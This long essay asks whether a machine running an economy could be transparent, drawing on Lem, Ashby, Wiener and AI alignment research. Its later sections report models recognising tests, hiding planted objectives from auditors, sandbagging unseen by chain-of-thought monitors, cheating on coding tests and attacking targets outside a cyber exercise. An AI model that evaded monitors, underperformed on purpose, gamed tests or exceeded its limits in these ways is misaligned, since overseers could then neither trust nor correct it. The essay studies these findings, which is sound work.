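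A strong chess program may play a move that no grandmaster can explain, but spectators still know what the move is for. The rules of chess list every possible result, and the programmers can give each one a score, say 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A spectator who knows the scores can work out how much risk the program should take. If it can choose between a certain draw and a line of play with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing, it should take the risk, because its average score would be 0.6 rather than 0.5. The goal of "winning" would not settle this choice without the scores, since a player who needed only a draw to win the tournament would take the draw. A program that has learned to play may not follow its scores exactly, which is one reason why finding a machine's objective takes special methods. Governments have no such list of results,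 and their decisions have much wider effects than moves in a game.

An office that issues shop licences might publish every step it follows. It might require applicants to come in person, before ten in the morning, to a building twelve miles out of town, with a form that a notary has stamped that week. Anyone could check whether a refusal followed these steps, but their purpose might be unpublished. It could be to save on rent and staff, to exclude street traders who work in the mornings, or to protect the shops that already have licences. Past refusals would be consistent with all three purposes. The office could be transparent in every respect by Creel's standards, and its aim would still be hidden.

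As long as the steps stay fixed, applicants can predict every decision without knowing the aim. The aim starts to matter when somebody revises the steps. If a new bus line made the building easy to reach, officials who only wanted cheap premises would leave the rules alone, but officials who wanted to exclude the traders would think of another obstacle. The aim also matters to anyone who wants to object, because arguing against saving rent is different from arguing against protecting established shops. A fixed rulebook limits what a hidden aim can do, but Lem's machine offers no such protection because it learns from its mistakes and changes its methods.

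Lem's regulator may also contain no aim for anyone to find. In a simple cistern, rising water lifts a float, and the float's arm closes a valve to keep the water level steady. A plumber who takes the valve apart will find no description of the right level, which depends on the length and angle of the arm. Lem's regulator, which finds correlations and uses them to return the economy to equilibrium, could be a much more elaborate version of the same mechanism. If inspectors searched it and found no statement of purpose, they should not conclude that it was neutral or that somebody had removed the statement.

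Such a machine could still have an objective in the sense that its choices follow a ranking. But Lem also supposes that it may respond differently to the same situation. If it sometimes encourages late marriage rather than small families, and sometimes does the reverse in identical circumstances, its choices follow a loose ranking at best. There might be nothing more to know about its objective than that living standards tend to stay up. The citizens who suspect the licensing office can question the people who wrote its rules, but the builders of Lem's regulator could tell them only what target they had set.

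### Whether a machine able to govern must be opaque

Lem's view that the regulator of an economy would have to be a black box rests on the law of requisite variety, which Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. "Variety" here means the number of different states that something can take. Ashby presents regulation as a game in which a disturbance comes first, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. Here is such a table, with eight disturbances and two responses:

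| Disturbance | Outcome under response A | Outcome under response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |
| 7 | g | h |
| 8 | h | g |

A regulator that always gives response A allows all eight outcomes. If it gives A to the odd-numbered disturbances and B to the even-numbered ones, only a, c, e and g occur. No other choice can leave fewer than four outcomes. Under either response, the eight disturbances lead to eight different outcomes, so an outcome appears at most once in each column of the table. With two columns, each outcome can result from at most two disturbances, so eight disturbances produce at least four outcomes. To get the same outcome for every disturbance, the regulator would need that outcome in all eight rows, each time in a different column, which requires at least eight responses.

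In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes, provided that no outcome appears twice in a column. Ashby usually takes logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Variety can be measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. Eight disturbances have a variety of 3 bits and two responses have a variety of 1 bit. The difference is 2 bits, so at least four outcomes remain. A regulator may not achieve this minimum, because even one with eight responses fails if none of them leads to the required outcome.

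The requirement is often milder than this. Some disturbances die out even if the regulator does nothing, as a cold night barely affects a well-insulated house. If each outcome may appear twice in a column, two responses can reduce eight disturbances to two outcomes, and four responses can hold a single one. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, call this effect buffering and use it to reject a popular version of the law, in which a regulator always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment, though it can only speed up or slow down its random movements. A regulator also rarely has to hold one exact outcome. If people can accept a, c, e and g, the two responses in the table are enough. Buffers such as grain stores, savings and insurance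 would also let an economy manage with a less versatile regulator.

Ashby's law does not address whether people can understand the regulator. He insists that it concerns the possible arrangements of a table and does not depend on the properties of machines. In one of his exercises, the outcome E equals R − 2D, where D is the disturbance and R the response, and the regulator must keep E at 37, so R = 37 + 2D. If D can be any whole number from one to a million, the regulator needs a million different responses, and this one-line rule supplies them all. A network that can only answer yes or no has just two responses, even if it has millions of internal numbers and is very hard to understand.

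A machine may also be impossible to inspect because it holds too many responses for anyone to read. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) quotes a passage in which Lem imagines a gramophone with a hundred trillion recorded answers to all possible questions. Anyone can understand how it works, since it only finds the right recording and plays it, but hearing every answer would take more than three million years at one second each. If every disturbance in an economy called for its own response, and the responses followed no pattern, a ruling machine would resemble this gramophone and nobody could survey everything it might do. If the responses do follow patterns, a short rule such as 37 + 2D can replace a million entries. How much pattern an economy has is an empirical question that Ashby's law does not answer.

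The law does limit what a single human ruler can regulate. In another of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they bring him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of what he would need for complete regulation. Ashby puts Hitler's power to regulate Germany at "1 man-power, and no more", though he adds that the claim needs testing.

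One response to this problem is to build a machine of far greater capacity. Another is to leave most decisions to many local offices, each with its own short rules, because their responses together can supply the variety that the centre lacks. Philonous wanted something similar when he complained in Lem's *Dialogues* of a society without reflexes. But Creel's account of climate models shows a limit to this solution. Scientists build these models from many smaller ones, and they can understand each part without knowing how the parts will interact. Similarly, citizens might read every local rulebook and still not foresee what the offices would do together.

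Brown also finds in Lem the argument that we should not expect to understand something more intelligent than ourselves. This is plausible for how such a machine finds its answers but less so for the answers themselves, since people can often confirm a result that they could not have found. Few people can work out in their heads which two numbers multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 and 97 do. Most policies cannot be checked this way, because their effects take years to appear and mix with the effects of everything else. The argument is therefore strongest for policy, where a ruling machine would make most of its decisions.

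### The dispute over interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) opposes building an opaque model and then adding a method to explain it. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants designers to make the model itself interpretable. In a talk with the same title, Rudin (2020) argued that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and can mislead, while an interpretable model supplies an explanation that matches what it computes. She added that interpretable models do not seem to lose accuracy in high-stakes decisions and may even gain some, because people who understand a model can find and correct its faults.

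Rudin (2021) defines a black box as a predictive formula that is either too complicated to understand or proprietary. This definition covers both Burrell's intrinsic and intentional opacity, and Rudin's best-known example shows why it helps to distinguish them. Glenn Rodriguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates the risk of reoffending. Rudin warns that a typing error in such a score can keep someone in prison for years longer. To catch such an error, a prisoner needs to see the data officials entered about him and a formula his lawyer can recalculate. Even a simple formula would not help him if the company kept it secret, so the case supports Rudin's demand for openness more directly than her demand for simplicity.

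One reply is that opaque systems sometimes perform better. Creel writes that the added complexity of modern neural networks increases both their performance and their opacity. Her leading example is the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors record 600 million particle collisions a second and the system keeps only about a hundred of them. Physicists have considered using learned algorithms that sort collisions faster than the old ones, but nobody would be able to reconstruct why one event was interesting and another was not. Some of their colleagues called the change "a nightmare". This does not directly contradict Rudin, whose claim is about high-stakes decisions, such as whether someone goes to prison. But it suggests that her claim is safest where experts can already name most of the factors that matter, which they cannot do for a picture or a particle track.

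Another reply is that explanations added after a decision can still be useful. A program called LIME explains a single decision by an opaque system by querying the system about similar cases and fitting a simple model to the answers. Creel describes its use in medicine, where doctors often avoid diagnostic systems that give no reasons, even when the systems would reduce errors. She thinks partial transparency can be enough for a particular goal. For example, a doctor who learns which symptoms counted most towards a diagnosis of flu can compare them with the patient's symptoms.

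Rudin's worry is still serious, because a simple model can agree with an opaque one for the wrong reasons. Suppose a system refuses parole to everyone with three or more arrests, and most of those people are under 25. A simple model fitted to past decisions might predict refusals from age instead. It could match nearly every decision and still give the wrong reason for every refusal. LIME can often avoid this mistake by changing the prisoner's age while keeping the arrests fixed. But its simple model holds only near the case in question, so a parliament can learn little from it about the system as a whole, even if a prisoner gets some idea of why he was refused.

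Rudin's claim about accuracy is also hard to extend from parole to government. People can compare two parole models because both make the same kind of prediction thousands of times, and records later show which released prisoners reoffended. A government that raises the pension age gets one result for one country and never learns what would have happened otherwise, so nobody can show whether a readable model would have done as well as an opaque one. Rudin also defines interpretability by constraints specific to a domain, and nobody has an agreed set of constraints for government as a whole. Her argument is therefore strongest for the single tasks that Lem was willing to give to machines.

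## Whether a machine's objective can be found out

Inspectors can look for a machine's objective by watching what it does or by examining its inner workings. If the machine regulates an economy, several objectives may fit everything it has done so far, and a longer record may not narrow them down much. Examining the machine's inner workings is harder. Researchers have started to measure how often auditors can find an objective planted in a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and the results are mixed.

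### A hundred quarters of good behaviour

Suppose a machine sets a country's taxes and spending every quarter. Its builders announced that its objective was to raise the median income, but some citizens suspect that it is to raise recorded tax revenue. In most quarters the same policy serves both aims, because people who earn more also pay more tax. Occasionally the aims conflict. For example, making street traders declare their takings would bring in revenue without making anybody richer.

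Say that the two aims call for different policies in one quarter in 200, and that these quarters come at random. The chance that 100 quarters include no such conflict is

(199/200)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

After 25 years, then, there is a 61 per cent chance that the machine has never faced a choice where the two aims favour different policies. If the citizens know that it hasn't, its record is no evidence of which aim it has, because a machine with either aim would have chosen the same policies. Anyone who started with even odds should still have even odds.

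The citizens may know slightly less than this, only that each of the 100 policies was the best one for the median income. A machine that pursued income would certainly produce that record, and a machine that pursued revenue would produce it 61 per cent of the time. If the citizens first thought the two objectives equally likely, the record raises the probability that the machine pursues income from 50 to 62 per cent. They would have to watch for 598 quarters, or about 150 years, to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one revealing quarter.

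Real citizens would probably do worse at finding out the machine's objective. The quarters that reveal it might occur only in emergencies, so decades of calm could pass without one. Economists would also disagree about which policy was best for the median income, and without knowing that, nobody could recognise a revealing quarter.

### Aims and competence

The example assumes that the machine is good at achieving its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. The goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Because their agents were humans, who make systematic mistakes, the observer also has to infer a "planner",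 which turns the reward function into actions. The observer has only the behaviour that the two produce together.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Applied to the regulator, their argument allows all of these accounts:

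- The machine wants to raise the median income and always chooses the best policy for doing so.
- The machine wants to lower the median income and always chooses the worst policy for doing so.
- The machine wants nothing and follows a fixed table of responses.

These accounts agree about every quarter, including quarters that nobody has seen yet, so 598 quarters would separate them no better than 100.

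Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not break such ties here. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so an agent that competently pursues high incomes and one that incompetently pursues low incomes are about equally simple. The table of responses is among the simplest accounts, since describing it takes little more than describing the behaviour. A realistic account of human goals and biases needs much more detail, though they offer this claim as a conjecture. Their results also depend on a "reasonable" choice of language for measuring simplicity. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

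As with the licensing office's unpublished purpose, the difference matters once something changes. If engineers improve the regulator's planning, a machine whose objective is to raise incomes will get better at it, while one whose objective is to lower them, and which has kept failing, will begin to succeed. The planning of Lem's regulator would change even if no engineer touched it. But builders can know more about a machine than an observer knows about a stranger. If their training method reliably produces competent planners, they can dismiss as far-fetched the possibility that the machine aims to lower incomes but plans badly. The theorem is therefore most limiting for people who can see only the machine's outputs.

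Even an observer who makes the right assumption about the planner cannot recover the goal exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains under the usual assumptions. They found it harmless as long as people use the inferred goal in the original environment, but they could not guarantee that the goal would hold in a new one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces one source of the ambiguity to a 2002 result by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. Certain bonuses for being in a particular state cancel out over time, so they never affect an agent's choices.

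Suppose a machine regulator has a bonus of that kind in addition to its main aim. It gains 9 points when it fills the country's granaries, loses 1 point in every later quarter in which they stay full, and loses 10 points when it empties them. It values a point in each quarter at nine-tenths of a point in the quarter before. Filling the granaries and emptying them a quarter later gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 points. Keeping them full forever gives 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0. Every other schedule also gives 0, so the bonus doesn't affect what the machine does. If an update then makes the machine value a point in each quarter at only half a point in the quarter before, keeping the granaries full forever is worth 9 − (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 8 points. The machine now has a reason to hoard grain that nobody could have detected from its earlier decisions.

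Skalse and Abate also found that an observer can be very wrong about an agent's goal if they are slightly wrong about how much the agent discounts the future or how the environment responds to its actions. Anyone inferring the aims of an economic regulator would have to guess both.

An observer who sees an agent in sufficiently different environments can infer a goal that carries over to new ones, even without identifying it completely, according to a 2022 proof cited in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Researchers have also begun to infer the rewards implicit in language models' training. *IR³* (2026) does this by comparing a model's responses before and after training, but notes that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025) uses the cases a model gets wrong to rule out some candidate reward functions.

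### Tests, and models that recognise them

Citizens could give a copy of the regulator a fictional quarter in which the best policy for income differs from the best policy for revenue, rather than wait for a real one. A single run might settle the question of its objective, which 25 years of observation had left open. Developers test language models similarly, by placing them in artificial situations that would reveal a bad objective. The test is informative only if the machine behaves in it as it would in office.

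Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a model can detect any sign that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, a finite set of tests cannot determine how it is disposed to behave in general. Good results show only that it belongs to a class of models that comply when tested. To show that a model can behave differently when it detects a test, he trained a small one to comply when a prompt openly announced an evaluation, and its behaviour changed when the same purpose was only implicit. The theorem is nearly true by definition, since it concerns models that differ only outside the tests, and his model did what he trained it to do. How much the result matters depends on how often ordinary models detect tests.

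Recent models often notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of an evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum setting the figure was 50.6 per cent. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo held that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model so often recognised the tests and the time for testing was short.

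OpenAI tried to get round the problem by replaying more than 54,000 real coding tasks from inside the company, with another model simulating the responses of the software tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these replays and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original work. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57 per cent fewer when OpenAI left out every case in which either model had shown such awareness. This is fairly good evidence that *expressed* awareness does not explain the improvement, but it does not rule out that a model recognises a test without writing about it.

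Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the whole environment might be a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fictional, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute adds that other companies' models have wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their limits, so the belief would be a weak safeguard.

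### Looking for a planted aim

Researchers examine a language model by studying its activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it works, and looking for patterns that correspond to ideas. To test whether such methods reveal aims, they need a model whose aim somebody already knows, so they hold auditing games in which one group plants an aim in a model and another tries to discover it.

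In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek rewards in ways its developers had not intended and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 study also introduced a technique that later auditors have used, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to guard its answers may still reveal what its training was about when it writes as the user. In another auditing game from 2025, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

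Four teams are a small sample, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, which ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models were trained on documents that described the behaviour and half on sample conversations. Each model was then trained, by a milder or a stronger method, not to disclose the behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

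| What the agent could do | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Converse with the model | 35.5% |
| Also have it continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Also have it write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Also supply the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Also adjust its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, and they worked because a helper model supplied varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than conversation. Tools that use the activations helped most with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession. These tools raised the success rate on those models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. The agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them on models that had received the stronger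 training. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and received the stronger training. The average success rate on them was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some individual cases are more encouraging. One model was sceptical of any law regulating AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 8 when it had a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features. The features concerned regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about those subjects until the bias appeared. The tool was less helpful with another model, which cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. It found features related to programming contests, but the agent still asked generic questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and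 colleagues observe that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, since checking one is easy. The citizens with the economic regulator had already done this when they suspected it of pursuing tax revenue.

These figures probably overstate what an auditor could do outside a game. The agent knew that somebody had planted something, and a grader with the answer picked out the correct guess from its ten, which no grader could do for a real auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops over a model's whole training. On the other hand, their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they expect a more capable one to use the tools better.

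The success of conversation and prompting is consistent with Santos-Grueiro's conclusion that evaluators need evidence beyond inputs and outputs, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny the behaviours but not to suspend them during an audit. Most prompting would fail against a model that behaved well whenever it recognised an auditor, and tools that read activations might then be much more useful than they were in this study.

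An audit that finds nothing is also weaker evidence that a model has no hidden aim than people may hope. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and her methods never raise a false alarm. If they detect 58 per cent of hidden aims, a clean result raises the probability that there is none from 50 to about 70 per cent. If they detect 22 per cent, it rises only to 56 per cent.

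### Reading what a model writes

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use a second model, called a monitor, to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. For a ruling machine, the text would resemble the minutes of a cabinet meeting. The text's value as evidence depends on whether the machine can reason without writing its reasoning down, and whether it can control what it writes.

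OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI measured this control by giving the models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In chains of thought of similar, moderate length, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. In one test, when told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote in its chain of thought about sunlight on a desk in a quiet room and then answered correctly.

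Models also need to write down less of their reasoning than before, which can leave a monitor less to read. The AI Security Institute tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, and Sol on problems that take people 3.6 minutes, although the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

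OpenAI then instructed the models to do badly on a test without letting the monitor notice. On one set of questions, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch the model underperforming covertly. Monitoring the model's actions as well helps a great deal with blatant misbehaviour, but much less with underperformance, because a deliberate failure looks like an honest one. A regulator that quietly neglected one of its duties would be hard to catch for the same reason.

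When OpenAI told Astra to solve hard mathematics problems in secret while doing other work, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the hidden task every time. OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside innocent text. OpenAI also points out that most of these results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra respects restrictions more often than Sol did. But the evidence that Astra behaves better also comes largely from tests, and Astra recognises tests more often than Sol did.

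A finding that involved no instruction to evade anything may matter more for government. OpenAI changed the information accompanying some medical questions and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer. When the changes concerned the patient's opinion, Astra's answers shifted, but its chain of thought justified them on grounds that looked independent of the change. Its final answers did acknowledge the influence more often than Sol's did. Citizens who read a ruling machine's minutes might likewise find good reasons for a policy that were not what had produced it. Human ministers also give such reasons, but other people can question them and sometimes find documents that they did not expect anyone to read.

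OpenAI does not know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and quite confident that no change of architecture caused the increase. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were nevertheless alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information repeatedly through the same layers. They worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard. OpenAI says that beyond a certain limit it will not accept further losses without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It wants auditing methods that do not depend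 on the chain of thought.

### From language models to an economy

Auditors can run today's models thousands of times and learn the result within minutes. They could do the same with a copy of a machine that regulates an economy, but they would need a fictional economy that the copy could not distinguish from the real one. OpenAI's replays of coding tasks give some idea of the difficulty. A model that had to pick the real record out of each pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would have meant that it could not tell them apart. The surroundings in coding tasks consist of files and error messages, whereas a test economy would have to include late and contradictory statistics and the reactions of millions of people. It would have to be plausible to a machine with better knowledge of the real figures than the testers had, though it would not have to forecast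 the real economy.

The testers would also have to suspect the right aims. If they listed twenty possibilities, such as employment, exports, stable prices or a quiet electorate, five well-chosen tests with two possible outcomes each could in principle single out one of them, because the results can combine in 32 ways. But no number of tests designed around the list would identify an aim that wasn't on it. The answer could also go out of date, because Lem's regulator keeps learning in office and an audit would describe the machine as it was when it was copied.

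An advisory body often does not need to know a machine's whole objective. In Lem's medicine case, it could copy the machine and alter one set of figures in the copy's data, so that the tooth medicine was no longer associated with fewer births. If the copy stopped promoting the medicine, the body would know that the machine was promoting it to reduce births, and could object to that purpose. A small change in the data would also be much harder for the machine to recognise as a test than an entire fictional economy.

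## A known goal that leaves things out

Suppose inspectors could easily read a machine regulator's objective and found that it ranked outcomes only by median income. Citizens could then predict which of two policies it would rank higher. But the objective would give no weight to clean air, time with their children or whether anybody told them the truth. Knowing the objective would help citizens only if they noticed these omissions and could still do something about them.

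### Wishes that come true

In his 1950 reply to Dubarle, Wiener worried mainly about the people who would own governing machines. Ten years later he had another worry, prompted by machines that could outplay their programmers. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes programs that play draughts, record past games and adjust the weight they give to features such as captured pieces until the weights fit the games they won. After ten to twenty hours of practice, such a program could clearly beat the person who wrote it.

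As with the chess program, that person could no longer predict the moves but still knew what they were for. Learning, as Wiener describes it in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), improves a machine's performance by some criterion of merit but doesn't improve the criterion itself. This is harmless in draughts, but Wiener worries about a machine that learns when to launch missiles. Fighting enough real wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so it has to practise on a war game, and somebody has to write the rules for winning. He warns that if those rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

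Wiener compares this to stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200. Nobody in the story misunderstands the wish, but the father doesn't ask for his son to be kept safe because it doesn't occur to him that the money could come from his son's death.

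Wiener warns in these stories that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they should be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People could therefore protect themselves either by getting the purpose right at the start or by keeping the ability to step in. Wiener thought keeping that ability was harder than it looks. He mentions patients whose muscles work but who fall over because they can no longer sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt despite having a working off switch, because he learns of the unsaleable stock six months too late.

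In *God and Golem, Inc.*, published the same year as *Summa Technologiae*, Wiener retells the story of the paw and discusses the "moral traps" in relations between people and machines. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he warns readers not to expect the future to be a "comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on them.

### Lem's literal machines

Lem wrote comic stories about the same mistake. In the first story of *The Cyberiad* (1965), the inventor Trurl builds a machine that can make anything whose name begins with the letter n. His rival Klapaucius tests it by telling it to do nothing. The machine sits idle, and the two argue about whether this fulfils the order. Then it starts removing things from the universe. Klapaucius begs it to stop, and it does, but it can bring back only things that begin with n.

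Both inventors know the order, which is very short, but it goes wrong because "nothing" can mean inactivity or non-existence. The story also shows a limit of Wiener's second protection. The machine stops as soon as it is ordered to, but this saves only what it hasn't yet removed.

The Twenty-fourth Voyage in *The Star Diaries* is closer to politics. Lem published it in 1954, according to Telltale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy*, ten years before *Summa*. Tichy, a space traveller, visits a people called the Phools in the English translation, who have given all power to a machine to establish harmony on their planet and avoid mass unemployment. The machine turns them into shiny discs and arranges them in pleasant patterns. The Phools don't seem to resist much, as the book's description on PaperBackSwap, a used-book exchange site, describes them as "docilely cooperating in their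 own destruction".

The machine turned the Phools into discs, which do not quarrel or look for work, so it succeeded by the standards of harmony and full employment. Those standards omit the requirement that the Phools stay alive. Hardly anyone would think to write that down, because no human government has ever had the option of achieving full employment by turning its citizens into discs.

A machine clever enough to run a planet would probably realise that the Phools didn't mean this. But knowing what people meant affects a machine's choices only if its objective refers to what they meant. A lawyer may likewise understand what the other side intended a contract to say and still hold them to the wording.

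### A theorem about incomplete goals

Stories can show that a machine that takes its goal literally might cause a disaster, but not under what conditions it would. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies those conditions for a simple mathematical model.

The model describes the world by *L* attributes, which are all the things a person cares about. The person's utility *U* rises whenever any attribute rises. Only states of the world where *C* ≤ 0 are possible. *C* also rises with every attribute, so once resources are fully in use, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the machine a score that depends on only some of the attributes. The machine then changes the world gradually and eventually brings the score as close as possible to its maximum.

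The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the score includes, and get a higher score. The world would therefore not yet have reached the state with the highest score.

Suppose a society splits 12 units of resources among three goods, and each good is worth the square root of its share. An even split is worth √4 + √4 + √4 = 6, which is the best possible total. A machine that counts only the first two goods gives them 6 units each and the third none. Its score rises from 4 to about 4.9, while the true total falls from 6 to about 4.9.

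In that example the machine does harm from its first step, because it starts from the best split. If it starts from a bad one, it does good for a while:

| Units of each good | Machine's score | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The score rises with each row of the table, but the true total peaks at the even split and ends lower than it began. Nearly three-quarters of the fall comes with the last unit taken from the third good, because people miss a thing most when they have little of it. Citizens who judged the machine by its early results would have had good reason to keep it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall for an imaginary website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement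 quality, diversity and community well-being, but score the machine on only two of these. Whichever two they choose, continued optimisation eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

The second result concerns unlimited losses. With square roots, the total cannot fall below 4.90, because the third good can contribute no less than zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any incomplete score eventually drives utility below any given level if a missing attribute can fall far enough and, for every level *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* form a compact set. Loosely, the compactness condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. They also show that the guarantee fails whenever this condition does.

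Replacing the square roots with natural logarithms gives an example of this. A logarithm falls without limit as a quantity approaches zero, which suits goods that nobody can do without, such as drinking water. The even split is now worth 3 × ln 4 ≈ 4.2. If the machine leaves a millionth of a unit for the third good, the total is about −10.2, and it falls without limit as the machine cuts that amount further. The machine's score rises only from 2.8 to 3.6.

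### How much of this applies to a government

The model assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others, which may be too pessimistic for a real economy. Sick people produce less, so even a machine that counted only income could raise it by keeping workers healthy. But this would protect people only while their work added to income. It would do little for the old, and less for everyone if other machines took over their jobs.

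The theorem also concerns a machine that pushes its score as high as it can. Other machines hold a score at a target, as a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. A regulator set to hold the score for the first two goods at 4 could give each of the three goods 4 units, which is the best possible split. But if a bad harvest cuts the total from 12 units to 8, the first two goods still need 4 units each to keep the score at 4, so the third gets none. The true total is then 4, compared with about 4.9 for an even split. Such a regulator may take nothing from the omitted good in ordinary years, but in a crisis the whole loss falls on that good.

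The model also includes only one person, whose preferences are consistent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave for future work how to combine the preferences of several people, which is where most political disputes begin.

### Changing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways to make an incomplete goal safe. The first is to forbid the machine to change anything the goal doesn't mention. Any rise in the score is then a real gain, but the rule may also block useful changes. At the first split in the table, the machine would have to leave 10 units with the third good, and the rest is already divided as well as it can be between the other two, so it could change nothing. The rule is also hard to write, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit, because the list of things to leave alone is presumably long and partly unknown. Lem's builders had the same trouble listing forbidden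 outcomes.

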